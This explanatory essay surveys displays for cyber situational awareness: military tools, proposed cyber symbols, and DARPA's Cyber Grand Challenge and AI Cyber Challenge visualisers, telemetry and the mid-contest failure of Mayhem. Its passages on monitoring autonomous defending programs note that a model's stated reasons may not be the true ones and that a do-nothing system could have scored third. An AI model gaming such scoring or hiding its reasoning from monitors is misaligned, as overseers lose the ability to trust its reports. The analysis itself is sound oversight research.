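Variety is roughly the amount of information needed to describe a system, including how its parts interact. If each of the thirteen computers in a network is either clean, infected, disconnected or a decoy, two yes-or-no facts describe each computer and 26 describe them all. A display could show all of this with thirteen boxes in four colours. But the computers also form 78 pairs, each of which either can or cannot communicate, so a full description takes 104 facts, three-quarters of them about connections. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of computers, and a network of 10,000 has nearly 50 million pairs.

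Malleability is the ease with which people and programs can change cyberspace, often with large effects from small changes. Salmond and colleagues observe that defenders rarely find a network in its official configuration, and that defenders' own small changes can interrupt important services or destroy data. A display's map of the network therefore goes out of date even without an enemy. A defending program also changes the network constantly. When it disconnects a computer, it changes the paths open to everyone else.

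Velocity is the speed at which information moves and computers process it. Events happen faster than people can follow them, and Salmond and colleagues add that machines cannot fully solve this problem because they too lack the capacity to collect and summarise cyberspace, except within a very limited scope. Each program people add to help is also software on the network, so it increases the variety that somebody has to understand.

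Cyberspace has been compared to a vast network of mechanical switches, in which the state of each switch depends on the others connected to it. A person can see a few switches and flip even fewer. To change one deep inside, the person must find a path along which a change will spread, and somebody else may close that path in the meantime. A picture of all the switches, even if anyone could draw it, would not show which paths lead where.

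Salmond and colleagues make a conceptual argument and present no experiment. They leave remedies to later work but sketch one, in which each machine agent looks after a small area and has its goals and authority written in a form that a computer can read. This seems promising for displays too, since a screen could show the operator exactly the limits that the program is applying. The paper's pessimism fits small networks less well. An operator with thirteen computers and one payroll can reasonably hope to understand the network, but nobody can hope to understand the whole internet, so any useful cyber picture has to leave out most of cyberspace. Designers have made quite different choices about what to keep.

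### What the cyber pictures draw

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Plan X programme in 2012 to let military staff plan and run cyber operations without writing code. Its best-known display was a large touch-sensitive table that showed a network as points and lines. Users could assemble a plan from ready-made blocks, and a later demonstration let them view the network from the inside through a virtual-reality headset. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office continued the work as Project IKE, which put more emphasis on the readiness of cyber teams and the risks of a planned operation. DARPA took Plan X to military exercises, but the public accounts mostly describe demonstrations and include no measurements of how much users understood.

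*A comparative analysis of visualisation techniques to achieve cyber situational awareness* (Llopis, Hingant and colleagues, 2018) applies two European tools to the same invented scenario, which makes them easier to assess. In the scenario, an intruder has infected a workstation on a military network that connects a main site in Madrid with units in Ferrol, Rota and Valencia. The Spanish tool, CyCOP, collects live data from security systems and links each router, server and laptop to the unit that owns it. It can draw a map with a heat layer for incidents, or a diagram that links an operation to its units and the units to their equipment. Users can also test how the overall threat level would change if certain incidents affected certain machines.

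There is some evidence that maps are useful for showing cyber threats, even though attackers do not physically travel to the servers they target. *Cloudbreak* (Staheli, Mancuso and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work at the Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in which interviews with users showed that a map gave people with little cyber knowledge a simple starting point. It also helped them spot threats aimed at a particular region or language. A commander who already thinks in terms of units and places will probably find "Rota has lost its satellite link", shown on a map of Spain, more useful than a diagram of routers.

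The Belgian tool, VISA, has two views. One puts cyber equipment, services and threats on an operational picture with conventional military symbols, including the enemy's expected next move towards the data centre. The other is a three-dimensional diagram that a user can rotate. A node's size represents its importance to the mission, and its colour runs from blue to pink as the threat grows. Three imaginary springs set its height. The node's importance and the attacker's interest in it pull it up, and security controls pull it down. In the scenario, staff consider removing the infected workstations and blocking the attacker's known addresses, which would lower the command service's node. Allowing only a few approved connections would lower it further.

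Height lets a commander in a hurry compare the two options easily, but it also combines three judgements into one number. A vital, heavily protected service can appear at the same height as an unimportant, unprotected one, and a user has to open the node to see the difference. Rules that experts wrote in advance set the strength of each spring, so the diagram shows those experts' opinions along with the measurements.

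Llopis and colleagues say that VISA's map supports the first two of Endsley's levels, perception and comprehension, and that the three-dimensional view was built to add the third, projection. They did not test these claims with users, and their comparison was qualitative. They did propose a test using Endsley's method, in which researchers stop a simulation and ask participants what is happening. For an autonomous defender, a good question would be which machine the program will disconnect next.

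The US Army took a more modest approach with Cyber Situational Understanding, which adds a layer to the picture that command posts already use. In *Digital cyber overlay strengthens operational picture for tactical commanders* (Bailey, 2022), its product manager compares it to a sheet of acetate over a map. The layer shows cyber and electronic activity in the area, with the risks and effects on the mission. III Armored Corps in Texas was the first to receive it, and the Army planned to equip about ten more headquarters within a year. Soldiers tried a prototype over three days and gave the developers feedback, but Bailey does not report whether they made better decisions with it.

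A related Army tool was tested under harder conditions. MITRE's *On a Quest to Field Better Cyber Awareness Tools for Warfighters* describes CMIT, software that maps how missions depend on particular computers. In a 2018 exercise, Army cyber defenders used it for a full week while another team attacked their network. The defenders gave positive feedback and asked for copies, which is better evidence than a survey after a demonstration. But MITRE built the tool and wrote the account, its engineers sat beside the users all week, and the account doesn't compare these defenders with others who worked without the tool.

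Staheli and colleagues cite a review which found that the designers of most published cyber visualisations had not consulted users. Evaluations afterwards relied mostly on surveys and other qualitative methods. Command centres do need help, since those that Staheli and colleagues worked with faced millions of alerts a day, but nobody has shown which of these visualisations a commander understands best.

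All of these tools mainly concern the network, the attackers and the human teams, and their published descriptions contain little about a defending program that acts by itself. On the night shift, CyCOP's approach could show that computer nine belongs to the finance department, and CMIT's could show that the payroll depends on it. An operator would still need another display to find out that the program disconnected computer nine, under what authority, and whether it will disconnect computer four next.

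### The case for standard symbols, and what they can hide

Each cyber tool described so far has its own visual conventions, so an officer who learns one has to start again with the next. In *Operational Graphics for Cyberspace*, published in *Joint Force Quarterly*, McCroskey and Mock (2017) argue for a common set of symbols that resembles the existing military ones. Both are retired officers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that helps the Pentagon evaluate cyber defence in exercises. They point out that only 3 of the 885 pages in the American symbol standard concern cyberspace, and those symbols cover physical locations but not the logical network.

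In McCroskey and Mock's scheme, a firewall appears as a fortification and an intrusion detector as a line of sensors. Servers are circles, workstations are squares, and red shading marks a device under enemy control. Cyber units have hexagonal frames. Login credentials are keys, yellow for an ordinary user, purple for a system administrator and green for someone who controls a whole network. They write that a general may not know that Mimikatz is a tool for stealing passwords, but will understand red arrows that go around a fortification.

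Their strongest argument is that military terms can preserve important distinctions. They use "breach" for an attacker who breaks through a firewall with an exploit, and "bypass" for one who logs in with stolen credentials. The two require different responses, because patching software doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen password. A commander who sees the bypass symbol can immediately ask whose credentials the attacker has. Common symbols would also make exercises easier to compare.

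McCroskey and Mock acknowledge that the analogies fail in places. Distance in cyberspace is the number of steps between computers, so the space between networks on their maps means little. Two sides can control the same device at once, perhaps without the defenders knowing, which is rare on land outside an insurgency. "Contain" and "fix", two standard tasks that involve holding an enemy in place, are not strictly possible in cyberspace. McCroskey and Mock keep both symbols but give them new meanings, so "contain" can stand for quarantining a malicious email.

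A tank officer will read that symbol in its old sense, in which a contained enemy battalion cannot leave. But an email can be quarantined while copies of it remain in other inboxes. Because the symbol is familiar, readers understand it quickly and are less likely to ask what the software has done. Patriot's crew had the same difficulty. They knew what a missile was, but the symbol did not show how loosely the computer had applied the term.

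The article's example battle has a related problem. Its map uses an arrow to show an attacker passing undetected through the defenders' sensors, which makes the danger obvious. Such a map is excellent for people evaluating an exercise, who can know what both sides did, but the defenders could not have drawn that arrow during the battle. Their live map would have shown an intact fortification with quiet sensors, which a commander might well have found reassuring.

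Simplification can also hide a defending program's mistakes. For clarity, McCroskey and Mock usually draw a handful of devices to represent hundreds. If the program wrongly disconnected 200 workstations, a map with six squares might not change, or one square might change and suggest a minor incident. A number beside the square would fix this if the software counted the program's actions separately from people's.

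Keeping the symbols and adding to them could meet much of the objection. Military symbols already have fixed places for short notes such as a time or a nationality, and VISA uses these for cyber equipment. A defending program's symbol could show its operating mode there, along with the number of machines it has disconnected and the time somebody last confirmed its status. The coloured keys could show what the program itself has permission to do. On the night shift, the commander would then see a green key beside the program and might ask why it needs control of the entire network. These notes all depend on data from the program. If it stops sending its mode, the symbol should show "unknown", because readers will otherwise tend to assume the last mode still applies.

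## How the Cyber Grand Challenge tools turned running programs into pictures

The cyber displays that armed forces have tried show little about programs that defend a network by themselves. In 2016 DARPA had seven such programs competing in its Cyber Grand Challenge, and it built the contest's displays around them for an audience. Two families of tools survive from the contest. The first, TraceAPI and Haxxis, drew the contest for spectators and analysts. The second is a visualiser that grew out of the CGC Monitor, which checked the competitors' software for cheating.

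### The rules

Seven teams each built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and repairs software flaws without human help. In the final, on 4 August 2016, each system defended one computer, and all seven computers ran copies of the same network services. The organisers had written these services for the contest and put at least one flaw in each. A system could submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that exploits a flaw in a rival's copy of a service. It could also replace its own copy with a patched version, or install a network filter that blocked or altered traffic. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds in nine hours and twelve minutes, or just under six minutes per round on average.

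Each system uploaded its moves to the organisers' computers, which installed the patches and launched the proofs, so the systems never attacked each other directly. Thompson and Vidas, who worked on the contest for about three years, call this a brokered game in their talk *CGC Monitor*. The organisers' computers also refereed the contest and sent every service many ordinary requests, called polls, to check that it still worked.

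The referee scored each service in each round by multiplying three numbers, availability, security and evaluation, which are defined in DARPA's programme for the audience, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of the service's scores for correctness and speed. Security was either 1 or 2, depending on whether the service's secret data stayed protected. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded proofs against rivals.

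Because the scoring multiplied availability by security, a patch could help or hurt. Suppose a patch slows a service until its availability is 0.7. If a rival's proof would otherwise have succeeded, the patch raises the product from 1 × 1 to 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. If no successful attack was coming, the patch lowers it from 2 to 1.4. A system might therefore have good reason to leave a flaw alone, and a spectator who saw an unpatched service could not tell whether the system had made that choice or had not found the flaw.

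### From a round's records to a picture

Each round produced a bundle of files. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which archives the tools, the bundle held the round's scores and events, including the filters in force, the replacement programs and the proofs of vulnerability. The contest computers had no outside network connection, so a robot carried the data out on optical disks.

TraceAPI read the bundles, presented each round on a web dashboard and passed the data to Haxxis, which drew it. Haxxis could generate videos automatically or let a user explore the contest. The user could start with the state of the whole game, then narrow the view to a single combination of filter, proof and patched program to see what happened inside the program when that proof arrived.

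TraceAPI had to run the program again to get that inside view. Vector35's *Trace-API* repository includes a modified copy of QEMU, software that imitates a computer. TraceAPI's workers ran a stored program in it and recorded an execution trace, a list of each instruction the program carried out, in order. The modified QEMU also did taint tracking, which marks data from outside and follows it as the program copies and transforms it. If a program jumps to an address that came from marked data, an attacker has probably taken control.

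The accuracy of a re-enactment depends on how repeatable the original event is, and Thompson and Vidas describe how hard the organisers worked to make the contest repeatable. Its operating system offered programs seven system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to receive data), while an ordinary one offers hundreds. The organisers also generated random numbers by a fixed procedure, using starting values to which DARPA and all the teams had contributed, so the numbers were unpredictable beforehand but anybody could reproduce them afterwards. A company replaying an attack on its payroll computer would have none of these advantages, because the result might depend on the clock, other machines or a random number that nobody had saved.

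The repository still includes a database from a complete run of the final, which anyone can install to browse the rounds. The database contains the submitted programs, filters and proofs, but only a small sample of the polls for each service. An analyst who wants to know why a patched service lost availability may therefore not find the request it failed to answer.

### The arena and the other views

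The arena view replayed a whole round. In DARPA's description, traffic flows from a black hub, representing the network, to seven coloured cards, one for each system. Hexagonal tiles on the cards represent services, and each service has the same position on every card, so viewers can compare how the systems handle it. Polls are white spheres that turn green when the service handles them correctly and red when it drops them. Proofs of vulnerability are cones in the colour of the system that wrote them.

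The referee sent thousands of polls to each service. If there were 1,000 for each of ten services on seven computers, a one-minute replay would have to show 70,000 spheres, or more than 1,000 a second. A viewer can't follow individual spheres but can see at once whether a stream is green or red. The cones are rarer and have a different shape, so they should stand out. Separating attacks from polls was easier than it would be on a real network, because the organisers launched every proof themselves and knew which inputs were attacks.

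Another view drew the score as a box, with availability as its height, security as its width and evaluation as its length, so the volume was the score. A service with values of 0.75, 2 and 1 has the same score, 1.5, as one with values of 1, 1 and 1.5, but the first box is low and wide, while the second is tall, narrow and long. The box shows the three components separately, unlike the single height in VISA's diagram, but people have to compare volumes by eye, which they tend to do badly. A scoreboard ranked the systems with ordinary bars and line graphs for anyone who only wanted to know who was winning.

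Another view gave each program a shape that software generated from the program's properties. Heavily altered programs looked less like the originals than lightly patched ones did, so a viewer could judge how much a system had changed its software. The shape could not show whether the change was any good, because a precise repair to one faulty line might alter it far less than a clumsy defence wrapped around the whole program.

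### Shapes from the instruction pointer

The most unusual picture was the filament view, which drew the execution trace as a line running from left to right over time. Loops in the line showed loops in the code, and a long straight stretch showed a jump to a distant part of the program. Icons marked important events at the instructions where they occurred.

The line needs only the successive values of the instruction pointer, a small store inside the processor that holds the address of the instruction it has reached. Suppose a program's instructions have addresses 1 to 10, and it repeats instructions 4 to 6 a thousand times. A graph of address against time climbs from 1 to 6, makes a row of identical teeth between 4 and 6, then climbs to 10. Someone who has never seen the code can tell that it contains a loop, roughly how long the loop lasted and where the program went next.

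Jordan Wiens, who built TraceAPI with a colleague, told a security mailing list that a picture needs at least a trace of the instruction pointer (Wiens, 2017, *CGC Wrapup Video*). Adding the instructions themselves, the contents of the processor's registers and the program's use of memory makes it much more useful, but Wiens found "a pretty surprising amount of value" in the shapes alone. Wiens is an expert who had spent a long time with the tool, and nobody seems to have tested whether other people can read the shapes. It is plausible that they can, because an ordinary email and a malicious one should take an email program along much the same path until the malicious one makes it misbehave. An analyst could lay one trace over the other and look for where they diverge.

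The shapes don't show the data, however. If a program copies 40 bytes one at a time into a space meant for 32, the line has eight more turns than it should. A viewer would have to count the turns and know the limit to notice the error, unless the overflow later sends execution somewhere unexpected.

### The CGC Monitor and its visualiser

DARPA was offering a little under $7 million in prizes to experts at breaking into computers, so the organisers wanted to be sure that nobody won by attacking the contest itself. They built the CGC Monitor, which simulated the entire contest infrastructure on Simics, a program that imitates whole computers down to the processor. During the final, the monitor ran on 32 servers, where it executed the competitors' patches, proofs and filters and checked for tampering with the operating system. Thompson and Vidas report that it found no attempts at tampering.

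The Monitor could also save a very detailed record of a program under attack, which another tool turned into an animation. The tool's documentation, DARPA's *Visualization of Executing Software*, describes a scene built in Unity, a video game engine. Each function (a section of code that does one job) appears as a geometric shape with one corner for each of its basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor carries out straight through. A line moves between the shapes as the program runs. A plane represents memory, a pipe represents input and output, and blocks of data travel between these and the functions.

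Several small scripts prepare the scene by extracting data movements from the trace and listing every call, return and jump between instructions. A final script merges these with the log of system calls and orders everything by processor cycle, the tick of the processor's internal clock. The animation can therefore include only events that move data or redirect the program.

### From a line of trace to the screen

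The documentation gives this sample line from a trace:

`inst: [c60f1956fd] <0x0000000008048081> 89 e5 mov ebp,esp`

The first word identifies the line as a record of an instruction. The number in square brackets is the processor cycle in base 16, about 851 billion. The instruction's address follows, then the two bytes that encode it. The rest is the same instruction in readable form. It copies a number from the esp register to the ebp register, which programs often do on entering a function to mark where the function's working memory begins.

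Nothing on the screen should move, because the instruction doesn't touch memory and the program continues to the next one, so the scripts have nothing to extract. A viewer would have seen activity a moment earlier, when a call brought the line to this function's shape. The instruction before this one is usually a "push", which saves four bytes to memory, so a small block of data would have moved to the memory plane.

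The sample log of system calls is livelier. It includes a record of a program reading some data, probably from a different run:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of call | read | The program asks for incoming data |
| Cycle | 2db39960f743 | When the call happened |
| File number | 3 | Which open file or connection to read |
| Buffer | bfffef38 | The memory address for the data |
| Number of bytes | 32 | How much arrived |
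| Data | 603f05… | The bytes themselves |

Here a block of data should come out of the input-output pipe and go to the function that asked for it, and its destination should appear on the memory plane. The 32 bytes fill the addresses from bfffef38 to bfffef57, near the top of the program's memory. Programs of this type usually keep the stack there, which is the working memory of the running functions.

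If the programmer had set aside only 16 bytes, the other 16 would overwrite whatever was stored next, possibly including the address the function should return to. The block would look the same, because the record contains the amount of data but not the size of the space set aside for it. The viewer would see the damage only when the function finished and the line jumped to an address the attacker had chosen.

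The animation also has to run extremely slowly, so like other slowed replays, it is a tool for diagnosis. The previous system call in the sample log came 165,336 cycles earlier, or about 55 millionths of a second on a processor that runs at three billion cycles a second. If the animation stretches this gap to one second, one second of execution takes about five hours to watch.

Even collecting the data takes time. In another sample record, a proof of vulnerability crashed a service after 0.26 seconds, and the replay in the Monitor took 18 seconds, about 70 times as long. The record includes the address where the crash occurred. These records don't show whether a service answered its polls correctly, because the Monitor could not determine that reliably, so the animation's data are better for seeing how a program was broken than for checking whether it was working correctly.

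### Why the program crashed and why the system attacked

These tools are good for explaining a crash. With the Monitor, an analyst could start from the crash and run the simulated computer backwards to find where a corrupted value came from. Thompson and Vidas used this method to examine every successful proof in the final.

Lincoln Laboratory's list of a bundle's contents includes scores and submissions, and the TraceAPI repository stores the programs, filters and proofs. Yan's *Challenge Information*, the archive's page for one service, lists the rounds when the service was in play (56 to 70), its two known types of flaw, and the patches and filters that the cyber reasoning systems deployed. None of these sources records the alternatives a system considered, how much it estimated a patch would lower its score, or what it expected its rivals to do, so they don't explain why it acted as it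 did.

The layout of the contest made the gap almost inevitable. Two cables connected each system to the game, one for its downloads and uploads and the other to give it a copy of the network traffic. The organisers received finished moves, and any record of how a system had arrived at them stayed inside the system. If a service was still unpatched in round 60, the display would have shown the same unchanged hexagon whether the system had failed to find the flaw, had rejected a patch as too slow, or had suffered a crash in its patching software.

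Guessing a system's reasoning from its results would be risky. Thompson and Vidas found that a system could exploit a flaw without identifying what or where it was. The organisers had planted 109 flaws in 82 services, and Thompson and Vidas counted 20 services with working exploits. Six of these exploits used flaws that the services' authors didn't know about, and four reached the intended flaw by an unexpected route. The patches were no better a guide, because they were generic defences that didn't really repair the bugs. A commentator who saw a successful proof and a new patch on the same service might therefore have been wrong to say that the system had understood the flaw and fixed it.

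Dave Aitel, a security researcher whose message Wiens was answering, called the pictures of running programs "next gen" but couldn't find a simple table of which services each team could attack. The scores didn't show this because they depended so heavily on performance. The raw data was available. Four months earlier, the security researcher Chris Eagle had pointed the same mailing list to a score file for each round, in a message quoted in Auto's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017). A table would have answered Aitel's question better than any of the animations.

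### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the subject with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025. The new cyber reasoning systems used language models and looked for flaws in the source code of real open-source projects instead of attacking each other. For each project, a system submitted patches and proofs of the flaws it found, and it scored higher if it was quick and accurate.

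For the semifinal in August 2024, a team led by Mark Griffin made 64 videos, one for each of 59 planted vulnerabilities and one for each of the five projects. As Griffin explains in *AI Cyber Challenge Code/Vulnerability Visuals*, each video shows a call graph, a diagram of which functions in a program can call which others. The project is shown in green, with the part a competitor's input can reach in yellow and the path to the vulnerability in red. In the videos about single vulnerabilities, the camera follows the red path to the crash, where diagnostic information appears.

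The videos are accurate because the team generated the graphs from the code. They are also easier for non-experts to read than the filament view, since anyone can see how small the red part is. But they show the task that the systems faced, not what the systems did. The semifinalists found only 22 of the 59 planted vulnerabilities, according to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the 2025 award ceremony. The other 37 videos each follow a path to a flaw that no system found.

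The final took place out of public view in the summer of 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA had a repository visualiser for the audience at the August ceremony. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* describes it as an interactive way to move through the projects' code and see how vulnerabilities are detected. Carney's slides also preview a tablet display that still needed design changes and final data.

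The finalists' telemetry was the closest thing to a view of their systems at work. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required every system to send data in the standard OpenTelemetry format, including the inputs and outputs of its language models. It encouraged teams to send more than the minimum, partly to help with visualisations of the competition. This was an advance on the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, whose bundles never included a stated reason for a choice. A language model's output can include one, although it may not be the true reason.

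There was also far too much of it to read. The seven systems made 1.9 million language-model queries, or almost four a second throughout the final. If each query and its answer together came to 500 words, one person reading four words a second without a break would need about seven and a half years to read them all.

No team could have used the telemetry to rescue its system during a round, because DARPA cut off the teams' access when the round opened. Teams could only review it afterwards, as in the night-shift example, to prepare for the next round. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes that the team scored nothing on some projects in the semifinal and then found in its logs that the system had failed while building them. On a scoreboard, that looks the same as being unable to find the flaws. The team made stability its priority for the final,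 but then lost most of its patch points because of a fault in submitting patches.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had the competition's database, the finalists' code and discussions with all seven teams, but still could not establish with certainty why several systems had failed in the final. The systems consisted of many programs running in parallel, and teams uploaded only selected telemetry. The runners-up, Trail of Bits and Theori, both stopped making progress partway through. The most likely cause was a project called Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once built. Another clue was that Theori's telemetry showed language models still working on first-phase projects during the third phase.

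The winner, Team Atlanta, failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. During those challenges its telemetry contained only heartbeats, the regular signals that a program is still running. An operator watching for heartbeats would have thought everything was fine, much as the valve light reassured the operators at Three Mile Island. A more useful signal would have reported progress, such as the time since the system last built a project or tested an input.

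Zhang and colleagues conclude that the telemetry mainly served live monitoring and scoring, and was poorly suited to explaining afterwards why systems had behaved as they did. The scoring rules may be part of the reason. DARPA used the telemetry to calculate each team's spending on language models, so it had to record model use thoroughly. Nothing comparable depended on a record of why a system had abandoned one flaw to work on another.

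The records did not show whether a system had lacked the ability to find a flaw or had broken down, so Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiments. They tried standard tools on all 63 planted flaws in the scored projects, one at a time under laboratory conditions. One common method, which feeds programs huge numbers of varied inputs, found 34 of them. Two ordinary patching agents, given the proofs, repaired 36 between them, including nine that no finalist had repaired. When finalists missed these easier flaws, Zhang and colleagues could sometimes identify the cause. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof once discarded valid proofs. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes for each flaw it tried to patch, and in one case building Wireshark used up most of that time. For other misses they could suggest only likely causes, such as a system-wide breakdown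 or too many tasks running at once. The search for flaws alone took 8,906 hours of processor time, and checking the patches took experts two weeks of work.

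## What people could see during the Cyber Grand Challenge final

The tools built for the Cyber Grand Challenge left a rich record for later study, but people following the final on 4 August 2016 had only the information that reached them that day. Mayhem, the winning system, stopped playing properly partway through. The referees' timed log, DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), lets readers work out who noticed and when. Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, has also described the day.

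### A contest at nine and a show at five

The systems started at 9 a.m. Pacific time in a hotel ballroom in Las Vegas. According to *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style*, DARPA's notes from the floor, the 5,000 seats in front of them were empty. The doors opened to the public at 3.30 p.m., and Communications of the ACM reports that the commentary ran from 5 to 8 p.m. DARPA had told the teams in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) that the audience would see the visualisations "on a compressed time scale". The show was meant to catch up with the contest at the end so that everyone could watch the result live.

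The contest ended at 6.13 p.m., well before the show did, so the audience saw the first rounds about eight hours late and the last ones up to an hour and three-quarters late. When the commentators welcomed viewers at 5 p.m., the systems were already in about round 83 of 96.

A delay is reasonable for a show because somebody has to find the interesting parts first. Wiens recalls that the analysts used TraceAPI's web pages during the event "to try to make sense of the chaos". The analysts' data normally left the sealed area on the robot's discs. At 1.36 p.m., during round 50, a referee also exported the data for round 43, which had ended about half an hour earlier, at the visualisation team's request, and a cadet caught the USB drive. At 2.11 p.m., to help with "story finding", the referees passed on a technical oddity in one of the services. A supervisor would have wanted a different kind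 of help, which one of the teams needed about an hour later.

### Mayhem falls behind

The teams sat near the stage and could look at some of the network traffic. In Vamosi, in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from ForAllSecure, team member Tyler Nighswander describes noticing that Mayhem had sent nothing in one round. This was strange, because Mayhem was supposed to send something against every service in every round, even a fake attack to distract its rivals. It sent nothing in the next round either, or the one after that. The team went to the referees, whose log gives these times:

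| Time (p.m.) | Round | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 67 | The team asks whether Mayhem has stopped submitting proofs of vulnerability |
| 3.18 | 68 | A referee finds Mayhem submitting proofs for a service no longer in play |
| 3.33 | 71 | The referees pause the contest to look for the cause |
| 3.54 | 71 | They restart it, having found no fault in their settings |
| 4.16 | 75 | They pause it for three minutes to discuss the team's request for a reboot |
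| 4.41 | 78 | They report a test showing that Mayhem's connection works correctly |
| 4.51 | 81 | DARPA's programme manager will allow a reboot if every team agrees |
| 5.10 | 85 | The referees learn that the teams have voted no |
| 6.13 | 95 | The contest ends |
| 6.52 | – | A referee notes that Mayhem submitted a valid proof in round 95 |

Mayhem was still sending proofs, but the organisers' computers were rejecting them before they could appear in the network traffic. The proof that a referee examined in round 68 was for a service that had left the contest in round 51, about an hour and a half earlier. The referees then checked Mayhem's last 300 failed submissions, and none was for a service still in the contest.

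To test their own equipment, the referees sent a deliberately faulty proof through Mayhem's connection. The proof named a current service, but its target and number of attempts were impossible. The referees' computer rejected the target and the number but accepted the service, which showed that it had the right list of services. Technicians also confirmed that Mayhem's hardware was fully working.

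The request for a reboot took longer to deal with. The team had asked for one if Mayhem had not submitted proofs for a few rounds. The first log entry omits the "not", and an hour passed before the referees paused the contest to put the full request to Mike Walker, the programme manager. DARPA's rules allowed for recovery after a serious hardware failure, but Mayhem had not had one. Walker later said that Mayhem had "simply stopped playing the game" and that full autonomy sometimes means letting a system fail.

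Nobody has firmly established the cause. Nighswander suspects a failed disk slowed the main database machine, so data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it. A teammate thought some fault appeared only after a long run, and the team had never tried one that long. Both explanations are plausible. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the third-placed team's account, reports that DARPA's practice sessions generally lasted about half an hour and that several systems showed signs of overload in the final. ForAllSecure had kept few logs because the contest would happen only once and nobody could fix anything during it.

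A growing backlog would also explain why a gradual slowdown looked like a sudden stop. Each service stayed in play for at least ten rounds, so a system three rounds behind could still attack it, but a system 17 rounds behind would miss many services, even if it was as busy as before. The team could see the machine's power use and temperature, and both suggested that it was busy. Walker had said "It means it's working" that morning about the blinking blue lights on the seven machines.

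The proof submitted in round 95 came too late to score, because proofs took effect in the following round and round 95 was the last.

### Why the scoreboard looked normal

Mayhem won with 270,042 points. Xandra came second with 262,036, and Team Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452. In an analysis updated in February 2017, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) used the public data to calculate that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and a $750,000 prize.

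An idle system leaves every service unchanged, so they all work perfectly. Under the contest's multiplication rule, each of those services earned 200 points in a round if no rival exploited it and 100 if one did. In round 80, for example, rivals exploited two of the 15 services, so an idle system would have scored 13 × 200 + 2 × 100, or 2,800 points, which is exactly what Mayhem scored.

The organisers knew that a system could score some points in the final by doing nothing. Price, Zhivich and colleagues explain in *House Rules* (2018) that such a system scored zero in the qualifying event, where the organisers tested every service against its known flaws. In the final, they expected the systems to keep changing their programs, which would soon make those tests useless, so only attacks by rivals counted. Those attacks succeeded against about a quarter of the services. Patching also took a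 service offline for a full round, so a system that did nothing avoided a good deal of self-inflicted harm.

fuzyll's round-by-round table shows how well this hid the failure. Mayhem built up an advantage of 11,927 points over the idle system by the end of round 39. From round 40 to the end, it scored 385 points *less* than the idle system would have. In each of the 24 rounds from 71 to 94, the two scores are identical. Yet over those 24 rounds, only Xandra among Mayhem's six rivals scored more than Mayhem did.

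Mayhem's lead over Xandra grew even while Mayhem was falling behind, from about 9,000 points after round 39 to about 10,100 after round 67, when the team raised the alarm. A spectator watching the totals would have concluded that Mayhem was doing better than ever.

A system that harmed itself was easier to spot on the scoreboard than one that had stopped contributing, because its score looked far worse. Computerworld reported that Rubeus, built by a team from the defence company Raytheon, issued a patch that apparently used so much processor time that it slowed other services on the same machine. This probably explains Rubeus's drop in fuzyll's table from 2,193 points in round 25 to 744 in round 27.

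fuzyll gives two caveats. The analysis trusts the organisers' scoring, which fuzyll could not fully audit. And some proofs may have failed against every real system because all of them had already patched the flaw, but would have worked against an idle one. In that case the idle score is too high. It would take 41 such cases, each costing 100 points, to drop the idle system to fourth. The second caveat matters less for rounds 71 to 94, when Mayhem seems to have been an unpatched target itself and its real scores matched the calculation.

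The referees noted at 5.16 p.m. that Mayhem was still uploading valid replacement programs, but its team captain, Alex Rebert, said it had stopped submitting patches. The scores fit Rebert's account better, at least until the last round, because a patch that took effect would have caused a round of downtime.

A line on the scoreboard for the idle score would have helped, but it could have raised false alarms, because Jima and Rubeus scored exactly the same as the idle system in round 45 too. The display would also have needed a count of each system's accepted and rejected submissions. Hundreds of rejections and no accepted proofs would have distinguished a broken system from one having a quiet round.

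### What spectators, teams and referees knew

Spectators mainly needed to know who was winning and what was worth watching. They got large screens, expert commentary and a correct ranking. They were less likely to understand the ranking because, as fuzyll found, the show displayed two contradictory scoring formulas within two minutes.

Viewers learned of the failure from Rebert, a member of the ForAllSecure team. The team's members had to give live interviews about a replay whose later rounds they already knew, and they avoided spoiling it. Rebert told the interviewer how excited the team was to be building a lead, and mentioned that the system had had a technical problem only when the replay reached round 60, with Mayhem about 10,000 points ahead. The failure was still easy to miss. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the announcement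 issued that night, omits it, as does *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016), a press report from the event. However, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported the next day that Mayhem had crashed more than halfway through.

The teams needed to know whether their systems were still working and, if not, why. Mayhem's builders could tell from the traffic whether it was working, because they had spent two years building it and knew what it should send. A stranger might not have noticed that anything was missing. To learn why it had failed, the builders needed data from inside the machine, which they couldn't reach.

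Nighswander says his team, ForAllSecure, did not know the score either, although Team Shellphish lists round scores among the data that the contest's interface supplied. The team knew that Mayhem was broken, assumed they had lost and started giving away their T-shirts. During the show they saw how many points Mayhem had earned early on and realised from a rough calculation that it might still win. For a while, the audience knew that Mayhem was ahead and the team did not, but the audience did not know that it was broken.

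The referees needed to know whether the contest was fair, especially whether their own equipment had caused a failure. They had the most complete data in the room and used it well once they had a question, noting the rejected proofs within about two minutes of logging the team's message. The rejections were already in their records, but nobody seems to have been watching for them. Knight Capital's staff had the same problem with the 97 emails that named the faulty router.

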